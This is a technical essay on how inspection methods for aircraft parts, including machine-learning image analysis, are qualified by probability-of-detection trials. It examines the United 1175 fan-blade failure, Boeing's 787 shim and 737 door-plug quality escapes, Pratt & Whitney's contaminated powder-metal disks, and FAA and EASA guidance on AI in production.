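On 13 February 2018, a United Airlines Boeing 777 with 378 people on board was about 120 miles from Honolulu when a fan blade in its right engine broke off near the root. The Pratt & Whitney engine lost most of its inlet and outer covers, and pieces of the blade probably made the two small holes investigators found in the fuselage. The crew landed safely, and no one was injured.

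The blade was hollow titanium, about a metre long. According to the NTSB, a fatigue crack had started on the wall of its internal cavity, where dye applied to the outside cannot reach. Pratt & Whitney had developed thermal acoustic imaging to find such cracks. Sound energy shakes the blade, the two faces of any crack rub together, and a thermal sensor records the heat from the friction. A computer turns the scan into an image, which an inspector evaluates.

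A scan of this blade in March 2010 showed a small indication where the crack began, and one in July 2015 showed a larger indication in the same area. Both times, the inspector attributed it to a defect in the paint that the process uses, and the blade went back into service. The inspector could have had the blade repainted and scanned again, or sent it to an engineer, who could have ordered an ultrasonic or X-ray inspection. A paint defect is unlikely to reappear in the same place five years later, so comparing the two images would have given good reason to look further.

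The two inspectors who used thermal acoustic imaging had each had about 40 hours of on-the-job training. Ultrasound inspectors need 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice, and eddy-current inspectors need 40 hours in a classroom and 1,200 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney did not have to meet a similar standard because it had classed thermal acoustic imaging as a "new and emerging technology" in 2005, in line with industry practice. That classification exempted the company from requirements for formal training, inspector certification and a senior (Level 3) inspector on staff. It still applied in 2018, after the company had inspected more than 9,000 blades. The company offered a training course but kept both inspectors out of it to clear a backlog.

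The inspectors also never learned whether the blades they rejected were actually cracked. They were used to false indications, because afternoon sun through the windows and workers who came in to cool off left ghost images on the scans. They therefore had little basis for telling paint from a crack. The NTSB identified the continued "new and emerging" classification, which led to the lack of training, as the probable cause and the missing feedback as a contributing factor.

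Afterwards, Pratt & Whitney reviewed the records of all 9,606 blades it had inspected, wrote a training curriculum, screened and tinted the windows, and installed warning lights and better air conditioning. In 2019, the FAA ordered initial and repeat scans of these blades.

Another blade of the same type broke on 20 February 2021, shortly after a United 777 took off from Denver, and the engine caught fire. The NTSB's investigation summary, *United Airlines Flight 328 Boeing 777 Engine*, cites inspections that missed low-level indications of cracking and were too far apart. The blade's last scan, in 2016, had shown several such indications, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary. The blade broke 2,979 cycles after overhaul, well within the required inspection interval of 6,500. The review of 9,606 blades after the first failure presumably included the 2016 scan, but it did not prevent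 this one.

These failures matter for any new inspection method, including one used in a factory. The inspection of the United 1175 blade captured the crack, but inspectors misinterpreted the image, and learned software would take over that interpretation. A model trained on Pratt & Whitney's records in 2015 would have received the image of this crack labeled "paint".

### How to prove what an inspection can find

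The Aerospace Industries Association distinguishes between using an inspection qualitatively, to check that a process is under control, and using it quantitatively, to find flaws of a given size. Before using it quantitatively, a company has to prove that the reading correlates with a specified type of anomaly.

The usual way to prove an inspection method is a trial on specimens with flaws of known size, in which inspectors record each flaw as a hit or a miss. Some instruments give a continuous signal instead. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) explains that a threshold converts this signal into hits and misses, so the choice of threshold partly determines the result.

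Statisticians then fit a curve of probability of detection against flaw size. A common form is

probability of detection = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × ln(a ÷ m))),

where a is the size of the flaw, m is the size that inspectors find half the time, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. If m is 1.0 millimetre and b is 5.4, inspectors find about 13 per cent of 0.7-millimetre cracks, 90 per cent of 1.5-millimetre cracks and 98 per cent of 2-millimetre cracks.

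The crack size found 90 per cent of the time, here 1.5 millimetres, is called a90. Because a90 is estimated from a limited number of specimens, engineers usually quote a90/95, its upper 95 per cent confidence bound. With few specimens this might be 1.9 millimetres, and a cautious engineer would assume that cracks up to that size could remain in the part.

A simpler trial uses flaws of a single size. If an inspection finds only 90 per cent of them, the chance that it finds 29 out of 29 is 0.9 to the power 29, or about 0.047. That is below 5 per cent, so a company whose inspection finds all 29 can be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate is above 90 per cent. Twenty-eight flaws would be too few, because 0.9 to the power 28 is about 0.052. If the inspection misses one flaw, the company needs 45 hits out of 46. Even an inspection that finds 95 per cent of flaws has only a 23 per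 cent chance of finding all 29.

The 29 flaws must be separate flaws, because repeated readings of one crack provide little information about others. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) asked five inspectors to read simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks. Each inspector read the images twice, giving 1,050 chances to find a crack. Differences between cracks accounted for most of the variation, although the inspectors also differed appreciably. For a very tight crack, changing its angle to the X-ray beam by a few degrees can make a clear signal disappear.

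The researchers simulated the cracks because making more than a hundred real ones at random places in a weld would be very expensive. For the same reason, many trials use artificial flaws, such as machined notches or pieces of plastic embedded in a composite. These are cheaper and their size is known, but a wide, straight notch is often easier to find than a tight fatigue crack.

### What changes when software reads the images

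Learned software can pass such a trial and still perform badly in production. Suppose a workshop cuts 60 notches with one tool, and a company trains the software on 31 of them and tests it on the other 29. A perfect score would show that the software recognises that workshop's notches, but real cracks may look different. The test is even weaker if scans of the same notch appear in both sets.

The 29-flaw rule also assumes a single attempt. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each with a true detection rate of 90 per cent, and submits one that finds all 29 flaws. If the versions' results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 62 per cent. Real versions resemble each other, so the chance would be lower, but still higher than the 5 per cent the rule allows. Lowering the alarm threshold until the software catches the last flaw in the test set has a similar effect.

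Software that flags every image would also find all 29 flaws, so the trial has to measure false alarms on sound material. If the software divides each scan into 1,000 areas and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, an inspector has to clear ten false alarms per part. ASTM (2021), in its guide to assisted defect recognition, considers a false alarm less critical than a miss. That is right for a single part, but an inspector who clears ten false alarms on every part may come to dismiss a real flaw.

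Conditions can also drift from those in the training data. A model trained on scans from a cool, shaded room might have had no examples of the ghost images in Pratt & Whitney's inspection room. Lenses get dirty, suppliers change a surface finish, and a new product may be thicker than any in the training set. The detection curve describes the software's performance only under the conditions of the trial.

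Retraining produces a new program, which needs its own curve. This is one reason ASTM's guide covers only systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. Manufacturers often report other measures of improvement. Turbomachinery Magazine (2024) reported that GE Aerospace and the inspection company Waygate had raised the precision of an engine-inspection model by 13.5 per cent, using a larger training set and software that confirms detections over time. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It can rise because the software raises fewer false alarms or because its threshold for flagging is higher, so missed flaws still have to be measured again.

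### Two recent proposals for aircraft parts

Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, tested learned models on two carbon-fibre parts made by Spirit AeroSystems. One was a stepped panel with 24 plastic inserts, each 6 millimetres square, and the other was a panel with stiffeners and 12 inserts of various sizes. A robot scanned both parts with ultrasound. The researchers had trained one model to spot flaws in top-down views, using simulated data, and another to flag unusual cross-sections, using only data from flaw-free material.

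The first model found all 36 flaws and made two false calls on each part. The second missed three. Two of these lay close to the back wall of the thickest section, where their echoes almost merged with the wall's, and the robot had only partly scanned the third. A slower model, which used the full three-dimensional data, settled the disagreements. The combined system found all 36 flaws and took 94 and 57 seconds on the two parts. For comparison, an inspector reportedly takes about 40 minutes to analyse scans of a midsize airliner's wing cover if it has no defects.

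Each insert in the first panel covered 36 square millimetres, less than the 60 square millimetres at which the company's documents start to treat a delamination (a separation between layers) as significant. But plastic inserts only partly imitate production flaws. Even if the inserts were a random sample of real flaws, finding all 24 would show only that the detection rate is at least about 88 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The result is promising, but it does not yet establish a probability of detection for a factory.

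Neumann, Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Based Certification Approach*, propose giving software a larger role in assessing printed aluminium aircraft parts. Their models would use a part's powder data, build monitoring and non-destructive inspections to predict its material properties, including the result of a tensile test that would destroy it. Each monitored value must currently stay within its own tolerance. Under the proposal, a part would be scrapped only if the models predicted inadequate properties from all its data together.

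The team would train on about 85 per cent of the specimens and check the predictions on the remaining 15 per cent. Those specimens would probably come from the same machines and powder, so the check is weak evidence of how the models would perform on a different machine or with a rare fault. The team also suggests dropping inspections that turn out not to affect the predictions. An inspection for a flaw that never occurred in the training data would look useless by this test, even though it might be the only protection against that flaw.

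### How the nuclear industry would qualify the software

The most detailed public guidance is *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which writes methods for inspecting nuclear power plants. The guidance also applies in principle to manufacturing and other industries. ENIQ's general framework, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing*, now includes it among the recommended practices in its fifth issue (2026).

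ENIQ's framework combines a written technical justification with trials on test pieces, and an independent panel judges both. The trials alone are seldom enough, because proving statistically that a method finds every kind of defect would take too many specimens. The justification adds physical reasoning, models and experience. For learned software, ENIQ expects less physical reasoning and more experimental evidence, because nobody can justify each of the model's internal parameters. Qualification therefore relies most on experimental evidence, which is the hardest kind to obtain.

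ENIQ requires the developer to freeze the software before qualification. The developer should keep three separate sets of data, one to train the model, one to monitor its training, and one for qualification. A blind trial on data not used in development replaces the usual pair of open and blind trials. The trial should include flaws smaller than the target size, to show how much margin the software has, and flaws that were scarce in the training data, because those may be its worst cases. The panel may require the software to find every flaw at or above the target size.

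ENIQ advises companies to monitor the false call rate after qualification. Sound areas far outnumber flaws, so a rise in false calls will usually be the first sign that the software is receiving unfamiliar data. The rate is easy to track, but it would not reveal a fault that weakens every signal, such as a failing sensor. Scanning a physical reference part with known flaws every shift would reveal that kind of fault.

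ENIQ also lists a novel technique among the reasons to consider qualifying an inspection, whereas in the United 1175 case Pratt & Whitney was exempt from formal requirements because it called its method new.

### What engine makers use

Engine makers have documented learned inspection mainly in overhaul shops and on engines in service. In autumn 2024, GE Aerospace deployed robots in an overhaul shop that scan turbine disks under white light and record every dent, crack and patch of corrosion. In *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026), the company's inspection lead says that a person still has to examine the screen and make the decision. AviTrader (2025) reports that GE's software for borescopes, cameras on a thin tube that inspectors pass into an engine, had been in use on its GEnx engine for three years. *Pratt & Whitney acquires Aiir Innovations to bolster AI-assisted borescope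 inspections* (McDonald, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Pratt & Whitney bought an Amsterdam company that makes similar software.

Rolls-Royce also uses learned software on borescope images. Its *Intelligent borescope method* describes a system that standardises pictures of turbine blades and helps inspectors decide what to do about wear.

There is less evidence from factories. Tunukovic and colleagues say that data analysis in industry is still mostly manual. In 2020, Rolls-Royce said that its AI work included robotic inspections of critical components, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Rolls-Royce announces breakthroughs in artificial intelligence ethics and trustworthiness*. The company presented that work as background to its Aletheia Framework.

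Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* (2021) is a free checklist of 32 principles covering social impact, accuracy and governance. Several apply to inspection. The company should compare the software's outputs with the range it expects, and should continuously run test data with known answers through the system. An approved independent method, which could be a person, should assess a proportion of the same data. The company must also state whether the person or the software has the final say, and justify the effect of sparse training data. The framework acknowledges that a training set for detecting anomalies may need to contain more of them than production does.

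The known-answer test is good at catching corrupted software. TechInformed reported that Lee Glazier, Rolls-Royce's head of digital integrity, described a version for engine data, not inspection. It processes data from half a million flights every 12 minutes and has to match the right answer to ten decimal places. But a test on stored images would give the same answers even if the factory's camera were out of focus.

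Independent checks of real parts are better at catching such changes, but they rarely find a missed flaw. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a year, 10 have a flaw, and the software misses 2 of them. If a person rechecks a random 5 per cent of the parts, the factory can expect to find one missed flaw every ten years. It would learn more by mixing parts with known flaws into those the software inspects.

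The framework does not set a flaw size or a probability of detection, so a company could satisfy all 32 principles without knowing its a90/95. Rolls-Royce does not present it as a certification method. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, Glazier described it as the ethical part of a set of six frameworks and said the other five were meant to lead to certification of AI for safety-critical uses.

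### Assistant, second reader or sole judge

When the software serves as an assistant, it marks suspicious areas, and the inspector still examines the whole scan and decides. This keeps a person responsible, and a tired inspector is less likely to overlook a marked flaw. But the marks also influence the inspector. Tunukovic and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors using automated tools often rejected correct results and accepted wrong ones, and other work suggests that people who rely on such tools get worse at the task without them. ENIQ therefore wants the software qualified even in this role. A company should measure the detection curve for the inspector and the software together, since that is how it will inspect parts.

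As a second reader, the software screens the images after the inspector has judged them. As with a build monitor and a final inspection, the two together miss far fewer flaws than either alone if their errors are independent. But a faint flaw is hard for both to detect, so the real gain is smaller. The gain also depends on who settles a disagreement. The United 1175 inspector saw the indication and attributed it to paint, so a software flag would have changed nothing if he had been free to dismiss it for the same reason. A rule that only an engineer could clear the flag would have given the blade a better chance of further testing. Using software as a second reader saves no inspection time, which gives companies a reason to give it a larger role.

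The next step is for the inspector to look only at the areas the software flags. This saves a lot of time, but inspection of every other area then depends on the software alone. In one version that Tunukovic and colleagues tested, two models worked separately and a person reviewed only their disagreements, so no person would have looked at a flaw that both models missed.

The main argument for letting software decide alone is consistency. Even experienced inspectors vary in their judgments, whereas a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same data. For a simple, mass-produced part with a few well-understood flaw types, software alone could well be safer than a bored inspector.

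For critical rotating parts the case is much weaker, because dangerous flaws are rare and some may be uncatalogued. At Pensacola, the etch inspector noted marks that matched none of his six photographs. A model trained only on those six conditions would have had no category for the marks either. A model that flags anything unusual might have caught them, but it would also have made more false calls. Tunukovic and colleagues rate the risk of full automation as very high, partly because learned models often fail on data unlike their training data, while a trained inspector can reason from general principles.

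Software making the decision alone would also need a detection rate above 90 per cent, since nobody would check its work. To show a rate of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need 299 detections in a row. If the developers had already used those 299 flaws to improve the software, the company would need a fresh set of 299 to test the retrained version.

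## Three recent escapes at Boeing and Pratt and Whitney

Since 2020, Boeing and Pratt & Whitney have discovered that they released aircraft or engines with defects their quality systems had missed, which are quality escapes under the FAA's rules. Boeing's 787 escape involved an automated decision, because software had calculated the size of the faulty parts. The other two escapes had more ordinary causes. Someone left four bolts out of a 737, and Pratt & Whitney made engine disks from contaminated metal powder. The cost of each escape depended heavily on whether the company could tell which aircraft or engines had the defect.

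### The 787 fuselage joints

Boeing assembles the 787's fuselage from large sections of carbon-fibre composite, some made in its own South Carolina plant and others by suppliers in Kansas, Italy and Japan. Cured composite is very stiff, so forcing sections together puts lasting stress into the joint, whereas aluminium sections flex a little when fasteners pull them together. Workers therefore fill any gap with shims, which are thin pieces made to fit. According to Boeing's *Matters of Precision* (2022), the surfaces that meet at a joint may vary by no more than 0.005 inches (0.13 millimetres), roughly the width of a human hair, over any 5 inches.

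Boeing had used automation to size shims for more than a decade, in a method it calls predictive shimming. According to The Air Current's *Boeing pulls eight 787s from service over structural issue*, robots scan the surfaces around a joint with lasers, and software generates the shims from the scans.

In August 2019 Boeing found wrong-sized shims in the joint between the two rearmost fuselage sections. Published accounts of the software's role differ. According to internal documents obtained for Aviation Week's *New Boeing 787 Fix Details Reveal Extent Of Gap Check Challenge*, the software mistakenly limited shims to 0.061 inches (1.55 millimetres) in places that needed thicker ones. A Boeing spokesperson said in The Seattle Times' *Boeing finds more 787 quality defects, broadens inspections* that the software had failed to flag shims thicker than the specification allowed. Citing the Wall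 Street Journal, MyNorthwest's *Boeing finds another manufacturing flaw in 787 Dreamliner* (2020) adds that Boeing reactivated a computerised quality check that had been turned off, and that the FAA found Boeing had not tested whether its shim production met requirements.

Taken literally, the accounts conflict, since one describes shims that were too thin and another describes shims that were too thick. All three accounts would be consistent if some gaps needed a shim thicker than the permitted maximum, the software made one at the maximum anyway, and the check that should have alerted an engineer was off. This is a guess that the public record does not confirm. If it is right, the system already had the data needed to catch the error. For example, a 0.061-inch shim in a 0.070-inch gap would leave 0.009 inches unfilled, nearly twice the allowance.

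The joint also had an unrelated defect. The inner surface of the composite skin was not flat enough in places, a flaw inspectors cannot see by eye. The Seattle Times suspected the automated equipment that makes the fuselage sections, but Boeing had not given a cause. Aviation Week's *Boeing Leans on Quality System To End 787 Crisis* later reported a mismatch between the engineering requirements and what the factories could produce. After Boeing improved the tooling that shapes the skin as it cures, the forward areas of the two rear sections passed every check against the original requirement. The earlier process apparently could never meet the flatness limit reliably, a problem that process validation should reveal.

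Boeing had reason to inspect this joint more closely. Aviation Week's *New 787 Problems Spotlight Boeing's Quality Issues* recalls that a 2014 FAA review had found significantly more shimming nonconformances in the rear fuselage than in comparable sections. Yet in 2019 Boeing planned to eliminate about 900 quality inspector positions, citing the new shimming tools as a justification, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Admits a New Manufacturing Flaw on the 787* (2020). People familiar with the FAA's investigation told The Air Current that Boeing had considered assembly of this joint a stable process that needed fewer checks (*Scarce data on 787 quality as FAA peels back onion on Boeing*).

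The combination of an undersized shim and an uneven skin could leave the joint unable to carry limit load, the highest load an aircraft should meet in service. In August 2020 Boeing searched its manufacturing data for aircraft with both defects, found eight, all built in 2019, and told the airlines to stop flying them. According to The Air Current, Boeing had extensive data on shims but little on the condition of the skin, so it could not tell from its records whether the skins on the rest of the fleet were flat enough.

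Boeing and its suppliers then audited the joints and found 57 nonconformances, 38 of them at suppliers. Fortune's *Boeing cuts 787 Dreamliner production, deliveries after finding new flaw* (2021) reported that the work was slow because checking a finished aircraft meant removing cabin equipment, and that by July 2021 the FAA was reviewing the analysis Boeing had used to choose where to inspect. During that review, Boeing also found gaps at the forward pressure bulkhead, the wall that seals the front of the cabin, and decided to replace the bulkhead on every undelivered 787.

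Boeing delivered only 14 of the aircraft between November 2020 and July 2022, and still had 115 in storage in October 2022. Each one typically took about five months to restore, inspect, repair and flight-test, including 47 to 63 days for the joints. The company expected total losses of about $5.5 billion. It now checks flatness as it builds each section, using a scanner adapted from the car industry and a final laser scan.

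The consequences for aircraft already in service have lasted longer. Boeing maintains in *787 Quality Information* that the fleet is safe, citing a fatigue test of 165,000 simulated flights that found no fatigue in the composite structure. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, publicly disputed the fuselage's long-term safety in 2024, and the FAA opened an investigation (Michigan Public, 2024). In December 2025 the FAA ordered inspections of forward pressure bulkheads on certain 787s because of excessive gaps and excessive force used to close them (FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025)). In August 2026 it issued another order over possible shim gaps where the lower wing skins meet the body (FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026)). In what appears to be the same matter, ch-aviation reports that Boeing found an outdated method of measuring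 shims in 2019 and corrected it, but did not give operators updated guidance until August 2025.

### The 737 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an exit doorway that planes with fewer seats do not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

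A door plug has to slide upwards before it can move outwards, and four bolts stop it from sliding. The NTSB concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Over earlier flights the plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch, until it slipped past its stops. According to a Boeing engineering review, one of the two lower bolts would have been enough to hold it.

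The fuselage had reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the bolts in place. On 1 September 2023 Boeing asked its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, to replace five faulty rivets beside the plug. A contract mechanic working for Spirit recorded the job as done on 6 September, but Boeing's inspectors found that the rivets had only been painted over. The mechanic later said he had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit then argued that the rivets were acceptable, but Boeing disagreed. By the middle of the month both companies accepted that reaching the rivets would require opening the plug.

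Boeing's procedure for disturbing a finished installation requires a removal record in the factory's production system. The record lists the steps for restoring the part and the people who must sign for each one, and it cancels the earlier inspection approval. Without it, the installation still appears as complete in the system. On 17 September, an entry in a separate messaging tool that staff used to coordinate work read "a removal needs to [be] written first". According to another entry the next morning, the door manager said a mechanic was opening the door. The plug was open by about 11 a.m., and nobody had created the removal record.

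Only one of the 24 people on the door team regularly opened plugs, and he was on leave that day and the next. Another worker, who had to move a stand away from the aircraft, found the open plug lying on the stand and strapped the plug up out of the way. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, after the door team had gone home. At about 6.39 p.m., a worker sent a photograph of the closed plug to discuss refitting the interior. It shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty.

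The inspector who gave the final approval on 20 September checked that her colleagues had signed off the rivet work but did not look at the aircraft. She had no instruction to check the plug because no removal record was attached, and the cabin wall already covered it. None of the workers who gave statements knew who had opened or closed the plug. Investigators worked out the timing from emails, text messages, photographs, timecards and badge logs. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, so the footage no longer existed when the plug came off.

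The procedure was hard to follow. It was more than 50 pages long, linked to several other instructions, and listed more cases in which a record was unnecessary than cases that required one. Boeing substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The procedure came up in 16 compliance issues between Boeing and the FAA from 2018 to 2023, and from 2020 Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about it. The NTSB judged that these corrections, all of which the FAA had accepted, had not worked.

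Boeing found records of 62 earlier openings or removals of plugs, on 28 aircraft, so the procedure did work in some cases. But these records cannot show how often workers opened a plug without recording it, and a reviewer who searched the system for problems with plugs would have found only the properly documented cases.

The FAA also had relevant evidence that it did not use well. Its inspectors documented 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023, but none named the removal procedure, although FAA staff knew of the procedure's history. The agency normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a problem dating from 2013 harder to see. The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), reached similar conclusions about the agency's ability to spot repeated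 production problems and called those processes "not effective".

The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process, and named the FAA's weak surveillance as a contributing factor. It also criticised Boeing's guidance on quality escapes, which mostly assumed there would be a defective part to examine, whereas the defect in this accident was four missing parts.

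No record could show whether workers had opened and closed other plugs in this way, so the FAA grounded the 171 aircraft of this type that US airlines operated or that were in US territory (*Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*). Operators inspected nearly all of them by the end of January. Every plug they inspected had its bolts, but without records nobody could have known that in advance. The FAA also stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production. Boeing took a $443 million charge in the first quarter of 2024 to compensate airlines for the grounding, and Alaska Airlines reported receiving about $160 million in compensation that quarter.

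Boeing has since revised the procedure and allows only people with extra training to start a removal record. It is also redesigning the plug. The new version adds a second set of restraints, prevents workers from fitting the cabin wall until those restraints are engaged, and keeps the removed bolts hanging on cords where people can see them. The redesign is probably the stronger protection because it works even if nobody fills in a form. In May 2025, Boeing expected to begin fitting it to new aircraft in 2026, once it was certified.

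### Pratt & Whitney's powder-metal disks

The Pratt & Whitney escape began earlier in manufacture, in the metal. The company's PW1100G engine powers many aircraft of the Airbus A320neo family, and its turbine disks are made from powdered nickel alloy. The manufacturer sprays the molten alloy into fine droplets to make the powder, presses the powder into a solid block at high temperature, and forges the block to shape. This gives a more uniform metal than casting a large ingot, in which the ingredients of very strong alloys tend to separate as they cool. But a foreign particle in the powder can end up anywhere in a disk, and a fatigue crack can start from it.

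In July 2023 Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, announced that metal powder made for engine parts between the last quarter of 2015 and the third quarter of 2021 might contain microscopic contaminants. Two earlier failures during take-off were early signs of the problem. In March 2020 a turbine disk made from powder burst in a V2500, an older engine type, on an Airbus A321. In December 2022 a compressor rotor, also made from powder, failed in a PW1100G. The pilots stopped on the runway both times.

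The FAA had already ordered ultrasonic inspections of some turbine disks after the 2020 failure, but Pratt & Whitney extended its concern to far more parts only after the second failure, in a compressor. It then reviewed the records of parts it had made and parts that airlines had returned, and revised its engineering analysis. It concluded that a flaw in the powder, similar to the earlier one, had caused the compressor failure, and that such parts could fail much sooner than it had calculated. Pratt & Whitney was therefore the only organisation with the data to connect the two failures, and it needed the second to do so. The connection was hard to see partly because the failed parts came from different sections of different engine models. Grouping failures by the source of the powder instead of by part number would have given an analyst a better chance of seeing a pattern.

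Factory inspection offers limited protection against this kind of flaw. Manufacturers examine disk forgings with ultrasound, but the echo from a very small particle may be too weak to distinguish from the metal's normal grain. The inspections that the FAA ordered in August 2023 look for the cracks that grow from such particles. Inspectors send the sound into the disk at an angle, which helps them detect cracks that a straight beam would meet edge-on. A disk that passes may still be contaminated and crack later, so some parts need repeated inspections or earlier retirement.

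Scanning the disks is easier than reaching them. They lie deep inside the engine, so the airline has to remove the engine from the wing and a workshop has to take it apart. In July 2023 RTX expected to remove about 1,200 engines within a year, out of more than 3,000 PW1100G engines built in the affected period. In September it raised the forecast by 600 to 700 shop visits between 2023 and 2026. Because workshops and spare parts were scarce, it expected an engine to spend up to 300 days off the wing.

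RTX forecast that an average of 350 aircraft would be on the ground from 2024 to 2026, with a peak of about 650 in early 2024. It estimated the total cost at $6 billion to $7 billion, shared among the engine's manufacturing partners, and took a charge of about $3 billion for its own share. Most of the cost was for airline compensation and extra maintenance. The total was more than Boeing expected to lose on the 787, although only a small proportion of the disks may contain a harmful particle.

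### What the records could identify

Boeing's shim data show the value of keeping measurements even when nobody examines them at the time. The scans dated from 2019, but Boeing did not search them for the dangerous combination until an audit found the uneven skin a year later. Boeing then identified eight affected aircraft out of nearly a thousand. It had few measurements of skin flatness, so each undelivered aircraft required months of work.

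The same case suggests that whenever software works within a limit, a company should record both the value the software calculated and the value actually used, and alert someone when they differ. If a drilling controller calculates a feed of 0.15 millimetres per turn and a limiter reduces it to 0.13, a log of only the actual feed will look normal. The result will look similarly normal if a program makes the thickest permitted shim without reporting that it reached the limit.

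The door plug is a harder problem, since a search cannot find an entry that nobody made. The production system did contain a clue, because workers could replace the rivets only by opening the plug. The inspector who closed the job told investigators that, under the correct process, a colleague should have checked whether the rivet work needed a removal and, if so, whether the removal record was attached. Software could make that check compulsory by keeping a repair order open until someone answers the question. An adaptive machine partly avoids this problem by logging its own adjustments, but it will not log a technician cleaning a sensor or turning an override dial.

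Pratt & Whitney's suspect powder came from six years of production. A manufacturer can avoid inspecting every disk from such a period only if its records separate contaminated lots of powder from clean ones. A bad version of a machine controller could create a similar group of suspect disks if a company installed it on every machine in several factories, and the version numbers in the machining records would show which disks were affected.

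None of the three escapes was caused by a learned controller. People left out the bolts, and the powder was contaminated before anyone machined it. The 787's shim software comes closest, but the accounts describe a program that calculated shim sizes from scans and applied a wrong limit, and none mentions a model trained on data. The engine failures at Pensacola and Los Angeles and the two broken fan blades on United's 777s did not involve learned software either.

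This is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, since few companies appear to use them on critical parts. An escape caused by one might also be hard to recognise from outside. Boeing's shim fault grounded aircraft, drew an FAA investigation and received years of press coverage, yet public accounts still disagree about what the software did. A company that had recorded only the finished dimensions of its parts might reasonably blame tool wear for a defect that a learned controller had caused.

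## What aviation regulators say about AI in production

The FAA and EASA have written a good deal about AI since 2024, but most of it concerns equipment on aircraft or in air traffic control. Neither agency appears to have published guidance specifically for learned controllers on factory machines or learned software that accepts parts. A manufacturer has to work out its position from a few passages in documents meant mainly for other readers.

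### The FAA's roadmap

The main American document is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. An advisory committee had asked for it because companies did not know what evidence the FAA would accept for AI on aircraft. The roadmap mainly covers how companies can show that AI used in flight is safe.

The FAA covers production in one short paragraph, in a list of places where the industry already uses AI. It notes that factories have robots and vision systems for quality control, and that AI could analyze production faults more deeply, for example by finding outliers in part tolerances. The FAA did a similar search after the Pensacola accident, checking drilling records for notes of broken drills and chatter. In that kind of work, an engineer reads the analysis and decides what to do. The paragraph does not cover software that sets a feed rate or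 approves a part.

The FAA roadmap's distinction between learned and learning AI, which matches the one between learned and learning controllers, is more useful to a manufacturer. The FAA expects the developer to assure the safety of learned AI before use, over the whole range of conditions it will meet, and to repeat this for each new version. For learning AI, the FAA concludes that "it is not possible to qualify each version", so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA thinks such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

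Process validation leads to a similar conclusion. If a controller updated itself after every disk and the company validated each version on a full-size disk, the company would have to cut up at least one disk for every disk it sold. Validating a process window instead would avoid this, but the evidence would then cover only the window's limits.

In 2024 the FAA thought the United States and other countries might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years. It gave lower priority to systems that keep learning in use, which it expected to remain a research topic for more than three years.

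The FAA's rule on responsibility clearly applies to factories. It makes companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created", in a passage that covers the whole safety lifecycle and counts manufacturers among the users of AI. A production approval holder therefore could not excuse a defective disk by blaming the firm that supplied the controller. The FAA also objects to describing AI as if it were a person, because this blurs who is responsible, and it states that AI is not accountable for anything. Software is thus unlikely to qualify as one of the "authorized individuals" who decide what to do with a nonconforming part.

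Assigning responsibility determines who is accountable for a bad disk, but not what evidence would show that a controller is good. Pratt & Whitney was responsible for its fan hubs in 1988 but still classified the new drill incorrectly.

### What the FAA has done since

In the roadmap, the FAA planned to draft two documents by the end of 2024. One was a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any plan to use AI in their systems or in preparing documents, and to discuss a certification path early. The other was a memo on machine learning in airborne equipment. The FAA also planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026.

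The FAA does not appear to have published the policy statement. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. The agency may still have shared a draft with only a few companies, because it works out AI questions with each applicant in project-specific "issue papers".

If the FAA issued the statement as planned, it would cover only some uses of AI in manufacturing. The FAA would expect a company that used a language model to write the validation report for a new disk to disclose this if the report supported an application. But a company that fitted a learned feed controller to an existing line might have no application in progress, and the controller would be neither an aircraft system nor a document. The FAA would be more likely to learn of the controller through a notice under section 21.150, if the company recognised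 it as a change to its quality system.

Some of the newer American policy concerns the government's own use of AI. A July 2026 policy from the DOT (2026), the FAA's parent department, covers its staff's use of AI on departmental systems. In November, Daleo (2026) reported in *Bedford* that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was exploring AI for certification work, among other uses. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* describes the post of chief adviser on machine learning, which focuses on aviation systems and aircraft software.

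### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024, is meant for safety-related uses in every field that EASA regulates, including production. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives that applicants can use until formal rules exist.

The 283-page paper gives production little space. Its annex on expected changes to regulations covers production and maintenance together in less than a page. Another annex has two worked examples for production and maintenance, one that plans corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has been used and one that finds damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. Neither involves a machine that changes its own settings. The chapter on organisations has a separate part for companies that design aircraft, but not for companies that build them.

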